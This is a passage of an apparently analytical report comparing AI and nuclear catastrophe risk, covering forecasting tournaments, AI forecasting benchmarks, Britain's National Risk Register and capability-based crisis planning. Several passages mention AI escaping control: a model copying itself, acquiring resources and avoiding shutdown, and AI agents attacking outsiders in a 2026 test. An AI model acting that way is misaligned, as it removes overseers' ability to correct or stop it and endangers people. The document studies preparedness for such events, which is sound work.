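| Group and threshold | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, catastrophe | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Superforecasters, extinction | 0.1 | 3 | 5 |
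| Domain experts, catastrophe | 0.35 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Domain experts, extinction | 1 | 9 | 5 |

In 2022, neither group ranked AI above nuclear weapons for the years to 2030. For 2050, AI ranks first in every row except the superforecasters' estimates of catastrophe. An official could cite this one tournament to support either ranking, depending on the threshold, the date and the group of forecasters.

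The participants' spending priorities followed yet another order. When the organisers asked them to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, both groups gave AI the largest share. Superforecasters did this even though they thought a nuclear catastrophe was more likely, perhaps because they saw work on AI risk as underfunded. After the tournament, they divided $50 billion in a hypothetical world that spent nothing on any of these risks, and gave the most to nuclear risk and the second most to AI.

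### Which experts gave which number

The domain experts' ranking is weaker evidence than it looks, because it compares two groups of people as well as two hazards. The 12 per cent for AI came from 30 AI specialists, and the 8 per cent for nuclear weapons came from 13 nuclear specialists. Self-selection does not seem to have raised the nuclear specialists' estimate of catastrophe, since the median was also 8 per cent among 45 experts from other fields and was 7.24 per cent among 15 general existential-risk specialists. On extinction, the nuclear specialists' 0.55 per cent lay between the other two groups' medians of 0.19 and 0.7 per cent.

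Accounts of the tournament also include a figure of 6 per cent, which is the median estimate, across experts in all fields, of the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100. It is easy to confuse with the AI specialists' estimate for AI alone, which also began at 6 per cent but finished at 3.

The experts were volunteers, not a random sample of their professions. About 500 people applied, and research assistants selected those who seemed to have relevant expertise. About 42 per cent of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. The movement has long treated AI as a leading threat to humanity. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who worried about AI more than most, met nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, though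 participants dealt with only a fraction of the others in the tournament.

### Why people high on one risk were high on others

Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. This may be reasonable, since someone who expects AI to make biological weapons easier to build, or nuclear crises harder to manage, should raise all three estimates. But the pattern could also come from a general belief that the world is fragile, or from a gloomy temperament. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the tournament could not separate these explanations.

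A general tendency to worry distorts a ranking less if the same people judge both hazards. Suppose a pessimist puts nuclear catastrophe at 8 per cent and AI catastrophe at 4, while an optimist puts them at 2 and 1. Both rank nuclear weapons first, by the same ratio. But if a study takes its AI estimate from the pessimist and its nuclear estimate from the optimist, AI ranks first, with 4 per cent against 2. This is a reason to trust the superforecasters' order more than the domain experts', even if the superforecasters' percentages are no more accurate.

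The geological record gives some guide to the risk of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids, and both groups put that risk at about 0.004 per cent by 2100. The experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters about hazards with no comparable record.

Very small percentages may also depend heavily on how researchers ask for them. In a separate survey, members of the public gave a median chance of 2 per cent for human extinction from AI by 2100. After the researchers showed them the odds of some rare but familiar events, such as death by lightning, the median fell to 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower. Some people were just picking the lowest figure on offer, since they did so again when the researchers removed the rarest examples. Superforecasters are used to working with probabilities and would probably move less, but as of 2024 the researchers had not tried this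 on them or on the experts. If a new format lowered the AI and nuclear estimates by different factors, it could change the ranking even if nobody had learned anything new about either hazard.

### Four months of argument

The organisers had hoped that debate would bring the groups' forecasts closer together. The AI experts' median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 fell from 6 to 3 per cent during the tournament, while the superforecasters' fell from 0.5 to 0.38 per cent. The gap halved in percentage points, but the experts' figure was still about eight times the superforecasters'. Karger put little weight even on this change, partly because news about AI safety may have reassured the experts.

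The format was partly to blame. According to Astral Codex Ten, McCluskey would rather have debated a few central disagreements, such as how suddenly AI might pass human ability, but the organisers asked everyone to cover at least 15 of 59 questions. Participants argued through written comments, and one recalled that replies often took more than a week. Some arguments also made no progress. When an expert cited Toby Ord's estimates, a superforecaster answered that they were one philosopher's opinion, not evidence.

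The people most and least worried about AI gave similar answers to most of the short-run questions. The median forecast for the arrival of an advanced AI system was 2046 among the experts and 2060 among the superforecasters. The two groups differed much more about its consequences. The AI experts gave a 25 per cent chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 per cent in some year before 2100, while the superforecasters put the chance at 2 or 3 per cent. The less worried participants generally expected regulation, caution and progress in safety research to keep dangerous systems under control.

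Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their existing views, especially when no result would come soon enough to prove them wrong. Those who believed most strongly in AI risk made extreme long-run but not short-run forecasts, and they overestimated how worried other people were. These findings fit the explanation but do not establish it, because someone who fears only systems far more capable than those of 2022 would also make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100.

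The groups' estimates differed by a factor of two for nuclear catastrophe and by a factor of seven for extinction from nuclear weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute inferred that the groups disagreed more about nuclear winter than about the chance of war. Forecasters also disagreed about the base rate. Most counted no nuclear catastrophes, since Hiroshima and Nagasaki fell far below the threshold for a catastrophe, but others started from one or two hostile uses in 77 years. One team found that this choice alone could change an estimate by a factor of ten or more.

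### The 2025 check of 38 questions

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts in their own fields were almost equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. However, individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably but did not beat the trend rule.

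Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. The table shows the probability that each group had given to what then happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
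| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology. This made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology, so they were not better judges of technology in general. Both groups expected climate technology to advance faster than it did. The experts had predicted that machines would remove 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

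The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the 38 short-run questions and their estimates of each long-term risk, so short-run accuracy has not shown whose long-run estimates to trust, as researchers had hoped it would. The most accurate quarter of participants did not consistently give higher or lower estimates than the rest. Many of the questions concerned rare events that did not happen or figures that change slowly, so they may have been a poor test of skill at foreseeing sudden change. More questions will resolve in 2030.

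The superforecasters' mistakes about AI progress may have decided their ranking, since their estimate for AI catastrophe would need to rise only 1.9-fold to overtake the one for nuclear weapons. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the estimated chance of an AI catastrophe rose from 6 to 15 per cent in the year after the summer of 2022, during which ChatGPT was released. According to Astral Codex Ten, the same proportional rise would take the superforecasters' figure to about 5 per cent, above their 4 per cent for nuclear weapons. But when the Institute went back to a few of the tournament's forecasters in May 2023, most had not changed their minds.

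Different expectations about the speed of AI progress explain only part of the gap between superforecasters and experts. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that by 2070 AI could cheaply replace all human labour, or change the economy as profoundly. Among those who replied, the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 per cent, and the experts' rose from 2 to 6 per cent. Even with this assumption, the superforecasters' median was lower than the experts' median without it.

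Forecasters have done better on AI more recently. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that median predictions for several tests of AI ability in 2025 were right or fairly close. The exception was Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where the median was 20 percentage points too low. This error matters because hacking is one of the most important abilities for estimating misuse.

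### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried specialists

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute followed up with a smaller project on AI alone. It recruited 11 people who doubted that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who thought it a serious possibility. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts, and the worried participants were all domain experts. The definition of catastrophe included a permanent collapse of civilisation as well as extinction. Over eight weeks the participants read, wrote and talked on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

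The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, while the worried group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take notice of AI risk, not because of the sceptics' arguments. Each side could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main cause of their disagreement.

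The two groups then searched for cruxes, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar body would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, learning the answer would close only about 1.2 points of the 22.7-point gap between the groups' estimates of the risk. This is partly because the sceptics saw only about a 1 per cent chance of such a finding. If it did occur, their estimate of the risk would rise about tenfold, to 1 per cent.

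Much of the disagreement was about timing. Both groups put the chance of AI that outperforms people at nearly all economically valuable thinking by 2100 at about 90 per cent. But the worried group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance of very severe harm from AI, such as extinction or the loss of half the population, within the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40 per cent. A ranking that runs to 2100 therefore covers most of the danger the worried group expects but little of what the sceptics expect.

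### A separate forecast of nuclear catastrophe

The Institute later ran a study of nuclear weapons alone, with many more specialists than the 13 in the tournament. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked how likely nuclear weapons were to kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median estimate was 5 per cent among 110 experts, 1 per cent among 41 superforecasters and 10 per cent among the American public. The typical expert or superforecaster spent nine hours on two surveys.

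The superforecasters' later estimate of 1 per cent is hard to reconcile with the 2022 tournament. It works out at about 0.05 per cent a year for an event that kills at least 10 million people. In the tournament, superforecasters gave a 1.83 per cent chance by 2050, or about 0.06 per cent a year, for an event that kills more than 800 million. The later figure should be higher, probably by a wide margin, because it also covers less deadly events. The groups weren't identical, and opinions can change in two years, but estimates from the same kind of forecaster still seem to vary by at least as much as the twofold gap that put nuclear weapons ahead of AI in the tournament.

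The threshold of 10 million deaths also allows a rough comparison with the Institute for Security and Technology's 2026 survey of national security specialists. Their median estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe of that size by 2050 was below 5 per cent. Nuclear weapons rank ahead on these figures, even though the nuclear estimate covers a shorter period. But the gap is small, and different specialists judged each hazard.

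Williams and colleagues also asked what would change the risk of nuclear catastrophe. The median expert put the chance of China invading Taiwan by 2030 at 25 per cent, and thought that an invasion would roughly double the risk and that a war between Russia and NATO would triple it. Experts thought that six policies together, including a secure communications network for leaders in a crisis, would halve the risk, and superforecasters expected a cut of 42 per cent. The groups differed fivefold on the size of the risk but agreed closely on how far those policies would reduce it. That supports the National Academies' view that analysts can compare policies more reliably than estimate an overall risk.

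### LEAP and AI forecasters

The tournament's AI forecasts predate ChatGPT. Since the summer of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, people in industry, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. The Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a wave of questions about whether AI will speed up its own development. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reported the eighth wave in June. In that wave, panellists forecast AI's overall effect on society and the arrival of human-level AI, and for the first time they updated an answer from the first wave. Repeating questions can show whether forecasters respond to new evidence, which a single tournament can't. But LEAP is about AI, so ranking AI against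 nuclear risk would still need nuclear estimates from the same people.

In its February 2026 survey wave, LEAP asked when AI would outperform superforecasters at forecasting. The median answer was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. In 2022, superforecasters had expected AI progress to come later than experts did, but on this question they expected it sooner.

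*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark that measures how accurately AI systems forecast future events. The benchmark sets new questions every two weeks, some from prediction websites and some from regularly updated data. During 2026 the best AI systems came close to the superforecasters' score, but whether they have matched it is disputed. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment rejects the claim of parity and says it has not seen AI equal superforecasters in its work for clients. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the comparison does have a real weakness because the human scores date from 2024. The Institute promised a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

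People still outperform AI systems in contests where both answer the same new questions. Metaculus runs contests between AI systems and professional forecasters, and *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that the professionals led in each of four quarterly contests up to mid-2025. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that in May 2026 standard AI models were approaching the accuracy of Metaculus users' combined forecast but remained far behind the professionals. Specially built forecasting systems were about nine months ahead of the standard models.

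Even if AI systems matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, that would not settle whether AI or nuclear risk is greater. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* lists short-run questions, such as whether fighting between India and Pakistan would cause 100 military casualties within four months and whether American authorities would report 10,000 cases of bird flu by the end of the year. In the 2022 tournament, participants' skill at short-run questions had no clear link to their estimates for 2100, and nobody has yet shown such a link for AI systems. AI systems have probably also learned from texts that quote Ord's table and the tournament's medians, so their agreement with either would not be independent evidence. They may be more useful for estimating the chance of events such as an invasion of Taiwan by 2030, because researchers will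 be able to score those forecasts within a few years.

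## National risk registers

A government has to plan for many hazards with the same emergency services, stockpiles and budget. Many governments therefore keep a risk register, a list of national risks that officials usually score for likelihood and impact. Officials score floods, epidemics, cyberattacks and nuclear accidents on the same scales, so a register seems to allow the direct comparison that separate surveys of AI and nuclear specialists can't provide.

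Britain's register is a good test of this because the government publishes its method and most of the scores. The latest edition, the *National Risk Register 2026*, came out on 14 July 2026. It is the public version of the classified National Security Risk Assessment and contains 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios.

### How British officials score a risk

Each risk belongs to a department or agency, which has to justify including it. An internal paper released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), written before a 2022 reform of the method, sets out the tests. The event had to be a credible possibility within two years. This generally meant at least a 1 in 100,000 chance in the next year or, for an attack, credible evidence that someone had the intent and ability to carry it out and that Britain was vulnerable. The event also had to be serious enough to challenge central government.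 Officials could leave out a risk if they had too little evidence to assess it, or if a more likely risk would have similar effects.

These tests work poorly for AI. If terrorists used AI to design a pathogen, the resulting pandemic would have much the same effects as any other, so officials could leave it out of the register as long as they thought a natural pandemic more likely. If people lost control of an AI system, there might be no human attacker whose intent officials could assess, and most of the evidence for this risk comes from laboratory tests.

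Once a risk is on the list, the department writes a reasonable worst-case scenario, the worst plausible version of the risk excluding very unlikely extremes. Officials score this scenario rather than the hazard as a whole. For a pandemic, the 2026 scenario is an unknown pathogen that causes illness in up to half the population.

Likelihood is the chance that the scenario happens at least once within a set period. According to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), the period is five years for accidents and natural hazards but two years for malicious risks, because these can change much more quickly. For accidents and natural hazards, officials rely on data, models and expert analysis. For attacks, they weigh the attackers' intent against their capability and the target's vulnerability, then turn these judgements into one percentage.

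Impact covers seven kinds of harm: to human welfare, essential services, the economy, public behaviour, security, the environment and international order. Officials score each kind from 0 to 5 and derive a single score, which depends mainly on the most severe consequences. The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025) gives these limits for the bands:

| Score | Likelihood | Impact: deaths | Impact: economic cost |
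|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Over 25% | More than 1,000 | Tens of billions |

The impact limits seem unchanged in 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* gives a ceiling of 200 deaths and costs in the hundreds of millions for a "moderate" risk in the new edition, which matches a score of 3.

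Experts from industry, charities, universities and government then challenge the scores. In the 2022 assessment, some expert groups covered a type of hazard, such as cyberattacks, and others covered a type of harm, such as damage to essential services, according to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*. Cyber specialists may be unusually worried about cyberattacks, just as specialists in any survey may be about their own subject. A group that looks at one type of harm across many hazards can more easily notice when one department has scored the same number of deaths more severely than another department has.

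Officials plot the results on a risk matrix, a grid that sorts risks by likelihood and impact. The government uses the same five likelihood bands for every risk "to allow like-for-like comparison", but it assesses malicious risks over two years and other risks over five, so their scores are not directly comparable. If a cyberattack has a 3 per cent chance in two years and an industrial accident has a 6 per cent chance in five, the attack scores 3 for likelihood and the accident scores 4. But if the yearly chances stay constant, the attack has a 7.3 per cent chance over five years, making it more likely than the accident. The matrix therefore tends to place the misuse of AI, like other malicious risks, too low relative to accidents and natural hazards.

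The summary matrix also omits uncertainty, which appears only on the pages for individual risks. A widespread digital outage, for instance, scores 4 for both likelihood and impact. Infosecurity Magazine reports a likelihood range from 1 per cent to more than 25 per cent and an impact range from moderate to catastrophic, so the outage could belong in any of nine cells of the matrix.

### The nuclear entries

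The table shows where the 2026 edition places the main nuclear risks, with some others for comparison.

| Risk | Impact | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | 5 | 5–25% |
| Water infrastructure failure or loss of drinking water | 5 | 5–25% |
| Civil nuclear accident | 5 | Under 1% |
| Larger chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks | 5 | Under 1% |
| Nuclear miscalculation not involving the UK or its allies | 4 | 1–5% |
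| Digital resilience failure | 4 | 5–25% |
| Cyberattack on data infrastructure | 3 | 5–25% |

The closest entry to nuclear war is "Nuclear miscalculation". The Cabinet Office's *Nuclear miscalculation not involving the UK* defines this as a state launching a nuclear strike because it wrongly believes an attack is imminent. Barrett and colleagues modelled the same mistake between the United States and Russia, but the register's entry excludes that war because the United States is a British ally. A nuclear attack on Britain is not listed separately on the public matrix, and the government says it does not publish some highly sensitive risks. An outsider therefore can't use the register to rank nuclear war as a whole against other risks.

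The government scores a nuclear strike abroad lower for impact than a failure of the water supply because officials count mainly the harm to Britain. According to AlterNet, the 2023 entry states that impacts "in the affected region would be catastrophic". This scoring method makes sense for planning British emergency services but is much less suitable for judging which danger is worse for humanity. Even for Britain alone, a score of 4 looks low if the strike led to a large regional war and Xia and colleagues are right about the resulting famine, because a worldwide food shortage would affect Britain too.

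The likelihood score for nuclear miscalculation fell from 5–25 per cent in the 2025 edition to 1–5 per cent in the 2026 edition. The guide to the new edition does not explain why. The historical record fits the lower band better. Even over five years, Laplace's rule gives only a 5.7 per cent chance that anyone will use nuclear weapons in war. The 2025 score was compatible with that figure only if nearly all the danger came from miscalculation by states outside Britain's alliances.

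The impact score for the loss of drinking water rose four bands, from the lowest in 2025 to the highest by July 2026, because new analysis had found much worse effects on essential services. This happened even though engineers have long experience of water systems, so the first scores for an AI catastrophe would probably be even less stable.

Terrorist use of a nuclear weapon is harder to find in the register because the government groups chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks by scale to protect sensitive information. The 2025 edition gave each group the average score of its members. A nuclear bomb in a city could be far less likely and far deadlier than the other large attacks, but the average would hide both differences.

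### AI as a chronic risk

AI is not plotted separately on the matrix. The government distinguishes acute risks, events that need an emergency response, from chronic risks, which weaken the economy, security or way of life over years. It has classed AI as a chronic risk since at least the 2023 edition, alongside climate change and resistance to antibiotics, and still does in the 2026 guide.

The UK government has assessed chronic risks separately since July 2025, in its *Chronic Risks Analysis*. The analysis covers 26 risks but does not score them for likelihood or impact, because officials judged that such scoring works less well for systemic, enduring risks. They instead reviewed the evidence, held workshops on possible futures and mapped how the risks affect one another. The entry on AI concentrates on the most capable models and discusses biased decisions, fraud, disinformation and job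 losses. It also links AI to two acute risks, because AI could help people design biological weapons and run more sophisticated cyberattacks. It mentions that AI may advance faster than safety measures but does not discuss systems escaping human control.

Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* reproduces a parliamentary question about whether the next National Risk Register would include loss-of-control scenarios. The Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis did not say whether it would. He answered that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology has a separate AI risk register, which covers the full range of AI risks to Britain, including loss of control. He gave no scores. Officials could use such a register to rank AI risks against one another, as Saeri and colleagues' panel did, but not to rank them against nuclear war.

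The 2026 edition covers AI mainly through other risks. The government added seven entries, and Defence Online (2026) links the update partly to AI, which is making cyberattacks more sophisticated and more common. The new entries include cyberattacks on data infrastructure and on water companies. *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (Cabinet Office, 2026) highlights another new entry, on interference in elections. That entry includes the "deterioration of the online information space", which would cover AI-generated disinformation.

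Departments must also give evidence of how chronic risks, including AI, make acute events worse. AI can therefore raise the score of a cyberattack or a biological attack without having a score itself. This avoids counting the same deaths under both AI and biological weapons, and it reflects the fact that AI is often a cause of harm rather than a separate outcome. However, the matrix does not show how much AI contributes to each risk. The new entry for a cyberattack on data infrastructure has a likelihood of 5–25 per cent, but the register gives no figure for the same attack without AI.

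Loss of control is the main gap in this arrangement, because it does more than make other attacks easier. It could also happen suddenly. When AI agents attacked outsiders during AISI's test in July 2026, the harm they attempted was a discrete event that people had to stop quickly, which fits the government's definition of an acute risk. That incident was far too small for a national register, but a larger one might start the same way.

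The government can take a danger seriously without giving it a score. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (October 2026) announced measures against the risks of increasingly powerful AI.

### Future harms and very large ones

A two-year or five-year horizon leaves out any danger further ahead. Over either horizon, British officials would assign a probability of zero to threat B in the earlier worked example, the weapon that nobody can build for five years, although its probability over 30 years is 22 per cent.

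The UK government (2026) reports that it now updates its risk assessments continually instead of on a fixed cycle, so it could argue that it will add a threat that is still years away as it gets closer. This works if the warning comes early enough. If a defence takes five years to build and the threat enters the assessment two years before it could happen, the country will be unprepared for the first three years in which it is possible.

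The top impact band also makes it hard to compare AI with nuclear war, because any event that kills more than 1,000 people in Britain scores 5, whether it kills 2,000 or 20 million. The upper limits of the lower bands rise fivefold at each step, from 8 deaths to 40, 200 and 1,000. If the scale continued this way, it would need 11 bands to cover the whole British population and 14 to cover everyone on Earth.

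The superforecasters ranked AI and nuclear weapons in one order for the risk of killing a tenth of humanity and in the opposite order for the risk of extinction. Both outcomes would score 5 on the British scale, so it would not show this reversal. That may not matter to an emergency planner, because the emergency services would be overwhelmed long before deaths reached a million, and a finer scale would not change what they could do. But someone deciding how much to spend on preventing each catastrophe needs to distinguish between the two outcomes.

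### One scenario for a whole hazard

A reasonable worst-case scenario is a single point on a hazard's exceedance curve, and the choice of point can decide the ranking. For example, a hypothetical flood and a hypothetical epidemic might each have a 3 per cent chance of killing at least 2,000 people. The flood cannot kill more than 2,000, but the epidemic's 3 per cent includes a 0.1 per cent chance of killing 2 million.

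| Scenario that officials choose | Impact | Likelihood score |
|---|---|---|
| Flood, 2,000 deaths | 5 | 3 |
| Epidemic, at least 2,000 deaths | 5 | 3 |
| Epidemic, 2 million deaths | 5 | 1 |

The epidemic ties with the flood if officials choose the milder scenario and ranks below it if they choose the deadlier one, even though the epidemic is at least as dangerous as the flood at every level of harm. The deadlier scenario scores no higher for impact, because 2,000 deaths already earn the top score, and it scores two points lower for likelihood. Officials might also reject it as too unlikely to be "reasonable", and then the worst outcome would not affect the ranking.

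A single scenario can also mislead planners. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) note in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that pandemic influenza topped the British register from 2008 to 2020. The register was right about the type of hazard, but the preparations did not allow for people spreading the disease without symptoms, as many did with Covid-19. "AI misuse" covers a wider range of events than "pandemic", from fraud to engineered disease, so one scenario would represent it even less well.

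### What reviewers recommended and what changed

In 2021, a House of Lords committee criticised British risk planning for its short horizon and heavy reliance on likelihood. The Royal Academy of Engineering reviewed the method in an April 2023 report and, according to Mengesha and colleagues, recommended preparing for a wider range of scenarios and paying closer attention to how risks depend on one another. Mengesha and colleagues argue that likelihood-based assessment fails for novel, uncertain risks such as those posed by AI.

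The government has made several changes along these lines:

| Concern | Position by 2026 |
|---|---|
| Horizon of two years | Five years for accidents and natural hazards, still two for malicious risks |
| One scenario for each risk | Extra scenarios where impacts or plans would differ substantially |
| Risks assessed separately | Eight linked scenarios, and evidence of how chronic risks worsen acute ones |
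| Slow or long-term risks | A separate analysis, without scores |
| Reliance on likelihood | Likelihood remains one of the two axes |

The longer horizon does little to help the register capture AI misuse, because attacks are still assessed over the shorter one. Mengesha and colleagues add that the classified assessment excludes risks below the 1 in 100,000 floor. If forecasters are anywhere near right, AI risk is above that floor, and the horizon is the more serious obstacle to putting AI on the matrix. Even the superforecasters' 2.13 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 averages nearly 3 in 10,000 a year, almost thirty times the floor, but they expected little of that risk to fall before 2030.

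### Other countries' assessments

The Dutch national risk assessment also scores scenarios for likelihood and impact, measuring impact against six national security interests. One of these is the international legal order, so a war between distant states can count as a harm to the Netherlands even if no Dutch people die. Norway's civil protection directorate analyses detailed crisis scenarios and rates the uncertainty of its findings as well as likelihood and consequences. Each Norwegian scenario describes a specific event in a specific place, so readers are less likely to mistake its score for a rating of the whole hazard. For the same reason, ranking the scenarios does not rank the hazards themselves.

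The United States took a more quantitative approach in 2011. Officials considered events that could have a national impact within about five years. They gave low, best and high estimates of how often each would happen and how much harm it would do, measured in units such as deaths and dollars. A 2015 draft of the *Strategic National Risk Assessment* gives low, best and high estimates of 0, 230 and 2,200 deaths from a nuclear reactor accident. On the British scale for deaths, these would score 0, 4 and 5.

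Estimates given as numbers of deaths have no top band, so they preserve the difference between thousands and millions. The American assessment also reported each type of harm separately and warned that the low estimate for one may not correspond to the low estimate for another. A reader who wants a ranking must first choose a type of harm, which is inconvenient but makes the choice explicit. Outsiders could not check everything because some material on nuclear terrorism came from a secret assessment. The 2011 list covered nuclear terrorism but included neither nuclear war between states nor AI, so it can't be used to compare them. A 2024 American assessment covers global catastrophes.

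### A guide to preparation

The British government can fairly reply to many of these criticisms that the register is for planning, not for deciding which danger is worst. The government picks a representative set of risks rather than listing every one, works out which consequences they share, such as mass casualties or loss of power, and builds general capabilities that would help whatever the cause. For example, a hospital that can treat thousands of burns patients is useful after either an industrial or a nuclear explosion, so its managers do not need to know which is more likely.

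This is a good reason not to quote the matrix as a ranking. But the government also encourages comparison. Its 2026 guide says the consistent scales let readers "compare different threats accurately and prioritise their actions", and it lists the country's "most significant" risks by likelihood and impact. AI is missing from that list because officials never scored it, but a reader could easily conclude that they consider it less dangerous than heavy snow, which is listed.

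Planning for shared consequences also works only if different risks have the same consequences. If an unreleased AI model copied itself onto rented computers and started to act against its developer's wishes, a government would need people who could detect this, an agency in charge and legal power to have the computers shut down. Stockpiles and field hospitals would not help at that stage.

### Planning by capability

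Mengesha and colleagues propose starting from such needs instead of likelihoods. Governments can ask who would be responsible if a model copied itself tomorrow without first estimating the chance that it will. Defence planners and Dutch flood engineers already work this way, testing their plans against many possible futures instead of relying on the most likely one.

The method begins with a library of scenarios in four classes: loss of control, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attacks and AI-assisted cyberattacks. Within each class, three yes-or-no questions give eight combinations of answers. For cyberattacks, the questions are whether someone intends the harm, whether only a few actors have the capability, and whether the AI acts without human approval. Choosing scenarios from every combination helps prevent the list from being too narrow. In an earlier American exercise,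 12 of the 15 planning scenarios involved terrorism, which skewed the list of capabilities towards that threat.

Raters then judge whether each capability, such as containing a deployed model, would be relevant to a scenario, whether a competent government could use it without special preparation, and whether anything could replace it. They also rate its effectiveness and its harm to others. Governments can apply different decision rules to the same ratings. A cautious government might choose capabilities that help in many scenarios and rarely do harm, while one that fears extinction might consider only the worst scenarios.

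In a pilot, the researchers rated 13 of 65 capabilities themselves, each at most twice. They judged that all but one of the 13 would need advance preparation. Existing institutions seemed better able to cope with biological attacks and cyberattacks than with loss of control, and some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, with no substitutes. If that is right, Britain's general preparations would help least with loss of control, which it also leaves off its risk matrix. Mengesha and colleagues stress that the results are illustrative, and with so few ratings, the results could easily change.

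Coordination within government and with allies ranked first under nearly every decision rule, which suggests that a government could start there before settling how likely each crisis is. The exception was a rule that counted only capabilities able to change the course of a crisis decisively. Under that rule, coordination within government qualified in 4 per cent of scenarios, compared with 32 per cent for containing a deployed model.

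Britain already does something similar for other hazards. Its 2026 National Capabilities Assessment examined 23 response capabilities, and for the first time a separate team tried to find faults in the results. Mengesha and colleagues, writing before the government announced its October measures, described the assessment as Britain's only active route to preparing for a sudden AI crisis, because the risk register treats AI as a chronic risk.

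Capability planning still requires judgements about likelihood. If every scenario counts equally, the priorities depend on which scenarios are in the library, and adding more about loss of control would favour the capabilities that deal with it. Weighting the scenarios by probability would solve this but would bring back the forecasts that the method is meant to avoid, as Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge. The method also covers only AI so far. Adding nuclear scenarios could reveal capabilities that serve both, such as secure communications between leaders in a crisis. To choose between a team that can shut down a runaway model and more fallout shelters, a government would still have to judge how likely and how bad each disaster would be.

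## Problems with multiplying likelihood by severity

Officials in Britain plot likelihood against impact on a grid, but many organisations also multiply the two scores, so that a risk scoring 4 on both gets 16. The scores are only labels for bands such as "likely" or "moderate", although their product looks like expected harm. As Krisper (2021) explains in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, such scores show which of two bands is higher but not by how much, so multiplying them has no defined meaning.

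Krisper repeats an example that the risk analyst Tony Cox drew from a matrix in an American military standard. The matrix rates a machine that spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour as a medium risk, and one that spills ten pounds once a week as a high risk. Both spills get the top rating for frequency, but a single ounce counts as negligible. Over a week, the first machine spills 52.5 pounds, more than five times as much as the second.

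### Cox's conditions for a consistent matrix

*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) examines how closely the colours on a risk matrix can match the size of the risks, calculated as likelihood multiplied by severity. *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a post on the blog Eight to Late, works through Cox's argument as it applies to matrices with green, yellow and red cells and scales from 0 to 1.

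Cox set three conditions for a risk grid. Weak consistency requires every risk in a red cell to be larger than every risk in a green one. Betweenness requires a risk that grows gradually from green to red to pass through yellow. Consistent colouring requires risks of the same size to have the same colour. No grid can fully meet this last condition, because equal risks lie along a curve and the cells have straight edges. Cox therefore applied it only to red and green.

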